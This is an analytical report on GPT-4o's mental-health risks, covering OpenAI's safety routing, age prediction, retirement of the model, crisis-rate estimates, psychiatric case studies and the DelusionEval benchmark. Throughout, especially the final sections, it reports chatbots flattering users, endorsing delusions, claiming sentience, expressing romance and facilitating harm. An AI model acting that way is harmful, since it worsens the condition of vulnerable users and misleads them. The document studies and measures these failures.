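OpenAI's main safeguard for people who stayed with GPT-4o was to have another model answer some of their messages. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reports that the company began testing this system in the last weekend of September 2025. When software detects a sensitive or emotional subject, it sends the message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, regardless of which model the user has selected. Nick Turley, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), said that the system decides message by message, each switch is temporary, and ChatGPT will name the active model if asked.

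OpenAI first favoured reasoning models for such messages, but by October it was sending them to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025).

Because the router chooses a model for each message, GPT-4o can still answer parts of a risky conversation. Suppose a man writes that he has not slept for three nights because his invention will change the world. The router may pass this to GPT-5, which tells him to rest and see a doctor. If he then asks about the invention's battery, GPT-4o may answer. The conversation still contains GPT-5's advice, which may make GPT-4o's reply more cautious, but it also contains all of GPT-4o's earlier compliments. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's delusional replies had a lasting influence on its later ones, so a single cautious answer may have little effect after a week of praise.

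OpenAI has published no figures for how often the router misses distress or reacts to a harmless message. Many users disliked the router. Of the 57,419 #keep4o posts that Wu could interpret, about 8% were mainly about routing and other changes to how the model behaved. These users had a reasonable complaint about disclosure, because people who had paid for one model were getting replies from another and learned this only if they asked.

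By September 2025, ChatGPT was reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. This may help someone who has lost track of time, but it is unlikely to stop someone who believes, as Allan Brooks did, that he has to warn the authorities about a danger to global payments.

OpenAI added parental controls on 29 September. A parent sends an email invitation to link accounts with a teenager aged at least 13, and OpenAI then applies stricter rules by default. The parent can turn off memory and chat history, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress, but cannot read the conversations. These controls would have addressed part of what went wrong in Adam Raine's case, but they do not help a teenager whose parents never send the invitation because they think he uses ChatGPT only for homework.

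### Estimating users' ages

Age prediction is meant to reach teenagers whose parents have not linked an account, including those who lied about their age. OpenAI began introducing it on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active and how their use changes. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual or romantic role-play. ChatGPT also applies these limits when the user's age is uncertain.

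An adult whom the model takes for a minor can remove the limits by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, admits that the system "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The known figures come from press reports:

- The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at times taken about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million.
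- The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which takes this to mean one user in ten.

The first figure is a share of minors, while the second appears to be a share of all users. If both were right at the same time and ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, the system would misclassify 80 million people, giving 12 million minors adult access and 68 million adults a teenager's limits. The adults would have a reason to correct the mistake, but the minors would not. A stricter setting would miss fewer minors but restrict more adults.

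Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users it identifies as minors into a separate version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version may not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media tested it that autumn and called it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the promised protections did not work as OpenAI had described.

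Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version proves OpenAI can turn off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. Adults have a better claim than teenagers to decide what they talk about, but that is a weak reason to let a chatbot imply that it has feelings for them. Adults can be misled too, as when Thongbue Wongbandue, aged 76, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had declared its love.

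### "Code Orange"

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of this from four employees with access to the company's Slack.

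This is strong evidence of commercial pressure, since four people described the same message and it came from the head of the product. It also shows that Turley linked the new model's reception to a growth problem, although "safer" may have been the reporters' word and not his. It does not show that he asked anyone to weaken a safeguard, since a company can also attract more users with better search or faster replies.

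But some of GPT-4o's appeal was hard to separate from its risk. According to the Journal article quoted by ziyunli, people liked the model in large part because it was trained on users' choices between replies. A replacement that agreed with people less was likely to disappoint some of them.

By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. Less than three weeks after OpenAI began testing the router, he wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November and says feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" it. The model scored slightly lower than the previous version on the company's tests for mental health and emotional reliance. A warmer manner could well cause such a decline, but OpenAI has not explained it, and work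 on the model may have begun before Turley's message.

### The plan for adult content

Altman also announced in October that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. In 2021, after a dispute with the companion app Replika, OpenAI had banned developers from using its technology for adult content. A former OpenAI employee told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. OpenAI therefore had an early example of users depending on a chatbot that charged for sexual content.

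Altman defended the plan by comparing it to age limits on films and saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world." He said ChatGPT would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis, Fortune (2025) reported. He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal account reported in The Decoder. His post surprised OpenAI employees and came hours after the company introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing.

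In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its plan to allow erotic chats, and the members unanimously objected. They expected the chats to encourage unhealthy dependence and minors to gain access to them. One member referred to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that the company might create a "sexy suicide coach". The council could only advise, and OpenAI had already told its members that it would go ahead. Employees also worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships.

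TechRadar, citing the Journal, reports that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also objected and lost her job soon afterwards. OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". Her objections may have contributed to her departure, but the timing alone does not establish that.

OpenAI had first planned to launch the feature in December 2025. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, then expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. In early March the company postponed it again, and later that month it shelved the plan with no new date. The Next Web lists several reasons:

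- **Training:** Engineers struggled to make models that had learned to avoid sexual content produce it reliably. When they trained on sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out.
- **Age checks:** An error rate of about 10% was too high for a feature that had to exclude children.
- **Money:** Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

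OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 there was no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council unanimously opposed the plan in January, but the company did not drop it until two months later, when the engineering had gone badly and investors doubted that it was worth the trouble. The advisers may have influenced that decision, but the timing suggests that commercial judgement played a large part. That judgement protected users in this case because the expected income was small and the company already faced lawsuits over deaths. The company might have gone ahead with a riskier feature that earned more, despite the same objections.

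### How many people still used GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o in fifteen days. It said that GPT-5.2 accounted for the vast majority of use and that just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o "each day". It did not say whether this was 0.1% of daily ChatGPT users or of a larger group, such as weekly users.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) applies the first reading to an estimate of 100 million daily users, which gives 100,000 people. The estimate of daily users may be low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each day in spring 2025. Sherwood News cited the percentage alongside 800 million weekly users, which would give 800,000 people. The words "each day" make daily users the more natural denominator, so the total is most likely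 between 100,000 and 800,000.

Both readings understate how popular the model was among people who had access to it. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. If 5% of ChatGPT users paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. People who chose GPT-4o once or twice a week would also be missing from the count on most days.

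### The arguments over retirement

The case that OpenAI kept GPT-4o for money is stronger for August 2025 than for the following January. In August, OpenAI had just removed the model for all users, and customers were cancelling their subscriptions. By January, the model had between 100,000 and 800,000 users. Even if all of them would have left without it, keeping it would have preserved only $2 million to $16 million a month, at $20 per user. OpenAI gave up that revenue, which was small for a company valued at $500 billion.

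OpenAI publicly said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people still used it and its successors had improved. But people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer ones. If officials had known this since August, OpenAI spent six months selling a model whose risks it was struggling to contain, but the delay is easier to defend if they concluded this only after trying the router. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", according to Wu.

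The case against retiring GPT-4o includes users like Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, who cried when he heard the news. In the Journal's account, quoted by OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model*, he says that GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Nobody can check what would have happened without GPT-4o, either to him or to the people it is said to have harmed. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users would be losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend.

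*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on the sudden loss of AI support, adds that ending such support may be especially risky in rare cases of delusional attachment. So the people GPT-4o endangered most may also be those most hurt by its removal. Although this is a poor reason to keep such a model running, it is a good reason to withdraw it gradually and offer human support.

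OpenAI retired GPT-4o faster than that. It gave users fifteen days' notice, which is hard to describe as the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. Business and education customers had about nine weeks, because they could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. Users who had moved to GPT-5.1 for its friendlier manner lost that model too, on 11 March.

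### Studies of the users

Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found that people described the August 2025 removal in the language of mourning and betrayal. One regretted not getting to say goodbye to "Hugh", their name for ChatGPT. Her sample was 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days, according to The Decoder.

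Wu's study is larger and covers the retirement itself. It collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Posting reached its highest level around 13 February and then declined slowly. About 40% of the interpretable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and the reasons included:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
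| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

A post could count towards two of these. Many users were plainly attached to GPT-4o, but many also objected to a company changing a paid product without consulting them. This mixture complicates the view in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) that the protest was a grief reaction driven by attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models could do.

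Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which would be at most about 6% of GPT-4o's estimated daily users. People who campaign in public are probably more attached to the model than those who switched and said nothing. A survey of 604 people by the #keep4o community has the same sampling problem. Its organisers were also campaigning to save the model, and their press release includes a testimonial that two weeks with GPT-4o had ended five years of irritable bowel syndrome.

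Research on other products gives some reason to take the distress seriously. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users often described separation distress, depressive symptoms and isolation. The review's conclusions are preliminary, and it does not treat dependence on a companion as an established clinical disorder. It included only open-access studies, so it may have missed relevant work.

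None of this measures whether GPT-4o's users were better or worse off after February 2026. OpenAI could come closest to finding out, because it can search conversations for signs of distress and knows which accounts had been using GPT-4o. It could check whether those signs became more or less common in those accounts after the retirement, and compare the change with that in similar accounts that had already moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, and one would miss people who left ChatGPT.

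Some of those who left tried to rebuild GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service for outside developers, where it was still available. Such a copy would presumably lack ChatGPT's router and break reminders. Four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. When Wu wrote, the most recent fixed version still available was from November 2024. Outside researchers therefore can't use the API to test the GPT-4o that people used in spring 2025, when Adam Raine died and Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin had their crises.

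## OpenAI's count of users in crisis, and what medical records add

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress in their conversations, along with test scores for the improved model. Psychiatrists in Denmark and the United States have separately searched medical records for patients whose chatbot use may have made them worse. The records cover far fewer people than OpenAI's data, but clinicians had seen the patients.

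### The weekly estimates

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be too attached to ChatGPT. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

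These groups overlap, so adding them up counts some people twice. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. The two 0.15% groups include 2.4 million people if nobody belongs to both, but only 1.2 million if they are the same people.

Estimating a yearly total from a weekly figure also requires knowing how often the same people reappear. With 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were always the same people, to 29 million, if they were different people every week.

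The 0.07% figure is not an estimate of AI-associated delusions because, as Au Yeung and colleagues point out, it does not distinguish them from psychosis unrelated to chatbots. It may also leave out many people in delusional spirals, because OpenAI began with psychosis and mania and classed isolated delusions as a less severe signal. Allan Brooks, for example, was convinced for three weeks that he had found a revolutionary mathematical theory, but he might not have met the definition of a mental health emergency.

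OpenAI's May 2026 update on sensitive conversations gave new test results but no new estimate of how many users were in crisis. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

### How classifier errors change the count

To make such estimates, OpenAI writes a detailed guide to the signs it is looking for and has outside clinicians review it. An automated system then flags conversations that seem to match. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly because these conversations are rare.

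The effect of errors is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of users whom the system flags, s the share of real cases it catches, and f the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The true share of cases, p, then follows from

q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f)/(s − f)

If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, the true share could be very different. The error rates in this table are invented, because OpenAI gave none in its announcement and did not say whether it had already corrected the 0.07% figure for such errors.

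| Real cases caught | False alarms among other users | True number per week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 700,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,430 | Almost none |
| 40% | 1 in 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even a system that wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week among 800 million people, more than two-thirds of the 560,000 counted.

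Even that accuracy is hard to achieve if one flagged message is enough to count a user. Suppose the system wrongly flags one in every 100,000 messages, at random. Someone who sends 50 messages in a week then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false alarm, and someone who sends 500 has a 1 in 200 chance. Heavy users would appear ten times as likely to be psychotic even if they were all well. Anyone who uses such flags to study whether heavy use harms people has to correct for this first.

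The system can also miss someone planning suicide who uses a euphemism, presents the plan as fiction (as Adam Raine did), or never mentions it to ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who only hint at them. Its separate estimate for messages, 0.05%, includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan. The two percentages therefore differ in what they count as well as in their denominators.

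Delusions are even harder to detect, because the system has to determine whether a belief is a symptom. Belief in a sentient chatbot was a common theme in Moore and colleagues' chat logs, but tens of millions of Americans seem to hold some version of it without being ill. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults said AI systems were already conscious. A classifier that treated this belief as a sign of psychosis would flag far too many people, but ignoring it would miss some of the people in those logs.

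Nobody outside OpenAI has validated the figures, as Au Yeung and colleagues note. Checking for false alarms would take fairly little work. Independent clinicians could read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users and estimate the share of genuine cases to within about three percentage points. Finding missed cases would take much more work. If the system missed one user in 5,000, the clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 50,000 unflagged users to find ten missed cases. They would also need OpenAI's permission and a way to protect users' privacy.

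### Comparison with ordinary rates of illness

A product with 800 million weekly users will have many users in crisis even if it harms nobody. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, which would be about 2.7 million people among 800 million. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is about a fifth of that. Most people with schizophrenia are not acutely psychotic in any given week, and many would not reveal their symptoms to a chatbot, so the lower figure does not mean that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy.

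The comparison for suicide depends heavily on how long a crisis lasts. In US surveys, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and somewhat over 1% report having made a plan. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users make a plan each year. If each episode lasts two weeks, it will overlap with about three calendar weeks, so about 0.06% of users would be in such an episode in any one week. If each lasts eight weeks, the figure is 0.17%. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% could therefore be well above the ordinary rate or slightly below it.

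OpenAI's figures therefore show that many people in crisis use ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their crises. The figures are still a strong argument for better safeguards, because a company with a million suicidal users a week has to plan for them whatever caused their distress.

OpenAI's estimates also came too late to show whether the flattering updates of spring 2025 made things worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was not yet looking for distress then, so there is no earlier estimate for comparison.

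### Scores on difficult conversations

OpenAI released the improved model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). To compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5, the company used software to score both models' replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject, and estimated how often unsatisfactory replies occurred in live use. Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o.

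| Subject | August score | October score | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in live use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The scores are the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules, and the falls on the test follow from them.

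Three kinds of measurement show improvement, which is good evidence that it is real. But the clinicians found much smaller gains than the software measured, which may be partly because they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August GPT-5. The software also applied the same kind of detailed guide that OpenAI used to train the model, and a model can get better at following a guide than at helping people. Even the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so a score above 90% mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply.

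The August scores are the most relevant to release checks. In OpenAI's own later test, the model that had just replaced GPT-4o followed the rules in only about a quarter of difficult conversations about psychosis and mania. OpenAI's standard tests did not yet cover such emergencies, so this is another fault that the release process was not designed to find. The rapid improvement suggests that the fault was not especially hard to fix once the company measured it.

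OpenAI measured the remaining 9% failure rate on self-harm using conversations it deliberately chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The rate therefore cannot be multiplied by the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning to conclude that 108,000 people a week received a bad reply. ABC7 News came close to making this mistake when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

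An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 2% of real conversations about suicide are as difficult as the test, and the model fails in 9% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is then

0.02 × 0.09 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.7%

If each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation, about 8,000 would get a bad reply. That is still a lot of people, but it is less than a tenth of 108,000. OpenAI rated replies on multiple conditions, so a reply that offers a helpline but breaks another rule could count as a failure, just as one that encourages suicide would.

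The real failure rate could also be higher than the example suggests, if the chatbot fails in ordinary conversations in ways that the test doesn't cover. OpenAI's estimates for live use can't settle this, because the company reported only that the rate fell by 65%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI's later results show how much measured reliability depends on the choice of test. In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, and illustrated this with requests for self-harm instructions. In May 2026, it reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations where the risk of suicide or self-harm emerged gradually. If the rate of safe replies rose by half, it was at most 67% before the update, because a higher rate would have risen past 100%. The models had probably learned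 to refuse obvious requests for instructions before they learned to recognize a danger that built up over many messages, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean they had become worse.

### Danish and American medical records

Medical records avoid some of these problems, because the people in them have seen a clinician. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, at Aarhus University, studied the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched almost 11 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT.

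The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note independently and settled any disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, including:

- **Delusions:** 11 patients
- **Suicidal thoughts or self-harm:** 6
- **Eating disorders:** 5

The others had problems such as mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety, with fewer than five patients in each group. The general patterns matched earlier reports, in which chatbots reinforced delusions, helped people restrict calories or gave people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeated reassurance.

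The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total. This matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence, because the Danish figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week. The Danish figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of harm. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 0.2% of patients had a note that mentioned one. Yet *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study of German psychotherapy patients, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people in various German, British and American samples use chatbots for their mental health. Even if Danish patients used them far less, the notes must have missed most of the use. But the 38 cases shouldn't be scaled up to match, because a doctor is more likely to record that a chatbot agrees with a patient's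 delusions than that it helps him with everyday tasks.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports that harmful cases became more common in the notes over time. This may be because more patients were using chatbots, or because more clinicians started asking about them after reading the news. Østergaard concluded that people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about using chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that in 2023 he predicted chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He made that prediction well before most of the cases in this report, so he did not invent the theory to explain them.

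A larger American study followed in October 2026. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

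For comparison, the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of talking to a chatbot, and 17 people with psychosis who used AI in ways that seemed neutral. Half of the patients with AI in their delusions or symptoms might therefore have picked up the theme from the surrounding culture, as earlier patients did with radio and television. A clinician who counted every patient with delusions about AI would have doubled the number of cases.

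The researchers link the cases to GPT-4o because 24 of the 28 came after its release in May 2024. At a steady rate, about 16 would have. But ChatGPT's audience was also growing quickly, and doctors were becoming more aware of the problem. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search term "ChatGPT". The timing is consistent with GPT-4o being unusually harmful, but it would look much the same if every chatbot carried a similar risk and more people had started using them.

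Not every hospital has noticed an increase. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that what he and his colleagues were seeing in clinics and emergency departments "seems very different" from the press reports. This is consistent with the Vanderbilt study, whose 28 cases over 40 months amount to fewer than one a month for an entire medical centre, so many psychiatrists would see none in a year.

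Both hospital studies suggest that clinicians rarely record AI-associated delusions, even among people already receiving psychiatric care. The rate among chatbot users in general is still unknown. Neither study measures it, most users never see a psychiatrist, and people like Brooks may recover without appearing in any medical record.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as seeking companionship, talking through problems or learning about their illness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. The notes measure benefit no better than harm, but they show that patients also seek out chatbots for good reasons.

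Controlled trials provide better evidence of benefit. Moore and colleagues cite one in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot designed for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from healthier people choosing the chatbot. But some of the improvement may have come from receiving attention or expecting to get better, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist. The trial also tested a specialised product, so it is weak evidence that ChatGPT helps, and it cannot be used to judge the risk to someone with psychosis.

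*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026) reports potential benefits for depression and anxiety from Woebot and Wysa, two other purpose-built chatbots, but describes the evidence as preliminary. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that some therapy chatbots follow a decision tree with fixed rules. Unlike ChatGPT, a program of that kind can't give unscripted replies, such as endorsing a new theory of physics.

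In another study cited by Moore and colleagues, people recruited online struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' as more empathetic. This helps explain why people confide in chatbots. However, the ratings measure the same preference for agreeable replies that can make a chatbot sycophantic, and a therapist sometimes has to write a reply that people would rate lower.

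The evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm can both be right, because they mostly concern different people. A chatbot could relieve mild depression in thousands of users and worsen psychosis in a few. The average result would look good, and a trial that excluded people at risk of psychosis would not detect the harm. The average benefit doesn't excuse a company for omitting a safeguard unless the safeguard would remove that benefit.

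### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

Case reports are the most detailed medical evidence, but they can't establish on their own how much a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old with no previous psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using a chatbot. They caution that it is unclear whether such cases are new illnesses or existing ones getting worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), the doctors thought the chatbot had contributed to the patient's deterioration but was not the main cause. Had the patient's history left out the drug use, the chats might have looked like the only cause.

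The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and been the subject of the delusion in six, so it could have set off new symptoms in at most four. These judgements rely on medical notes and a rating system that nobody has clinically validated, but they agree with the chat-log evidence that chatbots are more likely to worsen delusions than to create them.

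Psychosis often develops over months before anyone diagnoses it, so the chatbot could have mostly made existing symptoms worse even though 61% of these patients were having their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are confused by what is happening to them and "hungry for answers". A chatbot that offers an exciting explanation could do particular damage then. This is also a problem for safeguards, because the user may have no diagnosis to disclose and may not believe he is ill.

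*The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Surveys have linked heavier chatbot use with worse mental health, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), but distress can also lead people to use chatbots more. It is well established that chatbots have validated the delusions of seriously ill people. This probably made some of them worse, though that is not proved. There is little evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

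OpenAI may already have better data from its A/B tests. The company chooses which users get each version in these tests, so a lasting difference in signs of psychosis between the two groups would be evidence of the model's effect on them. If OpenAI still has the conversations from its April 2025 trial, it could run its newer classifiers on them and have clinicians check the flagged conversations without knowing which version each user had. A trial of ordinary size could detect only a large effect, and it would compare two versions of ChatGPT, so it would not show how using ChatGPT compares with using no chatbot. But this analysis would directly test whether the version OpenAI chose for its popularity was worse for vulnerable users than the one it replaced.

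## Tests of whether newer models still fail

Researchers can test whether newer chatbots respond better than older ones to the same user by giving several models the same messages and comparing the replies. Hospital records and OpenAI's weekly estimates do not allow this comparison. In most of these tests, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed delusions much less often than GPT-4o did, while xAI's Grok and several of Google's Gemini models still endorsed them often. Every model failed at something, and some new versions did worse than the ones they replaced.

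### How DelusionEval works

Most tests use invented users. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, instead used real conversations from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier chat-log study. The test, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. The team cut the logs into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages. Software picked out stretches in which the original chatbot had often shown a particular behaviour, and eight researchers checked them and removed identifying details. This left 589 different histories containing 12,591 messages.
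2. The model under test receives a history up to one of the user's messages and writes a single reply.
3. For the user's next message, the model gets the original transcript again, including the original chatbot's reply. Its own replies therefore never affect the rest of the conversation.
4. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. The behaviour counts as present if the score reaches a cutoff of 5, 7 or 9, depending on the behaviour.

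There are 16 behaviours. Five are sycophantic, four are delusional (such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient), three concern the relationship with the user, two facilitate harm and two discourage it. A model's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that reach the cutoff:

S = Σₕ Σᵤ s(h,u) / Σₕ U(h)

Here s(h,u) is 1 if the reply to user message u in history h reaches the cutoff and 0 otherwise, and U(h) is the number of replies scored in that history.

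In an invented example with two histories and a cutoff of 7, the judge gives the four replies in the first history 9, 7, 3 and 8, and the six replies in the second 2, 0, 7, 6, 1 and 5. Three replies reach the cutoff in the first history and one in the second, so S = (3 + 1)/(4 + 6) = 40%. The formula gives longer histories more weight, and averaging the two histories' rates would give 46% instead. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would raise the score to 50%, so the percentages depend partly on the cutoff the researchers chose.

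### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4

Delusional replies fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The table shows four of the 16 behaviours.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
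| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

Every model gave fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots, but this comparison overstates how much safer they are. The researchers had chosen these histories because the original replies were bad, so even an equally unsafe model would probably do better on the same histories. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time when the researchers ran it again, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Some of the difference may also come from ChatGPT's memory, its system prompt or a different version of GPT-4o.

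GPT-4o's second attempt is therefore a fairer baseline. Grok 4.20 improved least on the original replies, and 70.0% of its replies were delusional, a higher share than GPT-4o's. It facilitated harm in 11.6% of replies, about the same as the original chatbots' 11.7%.

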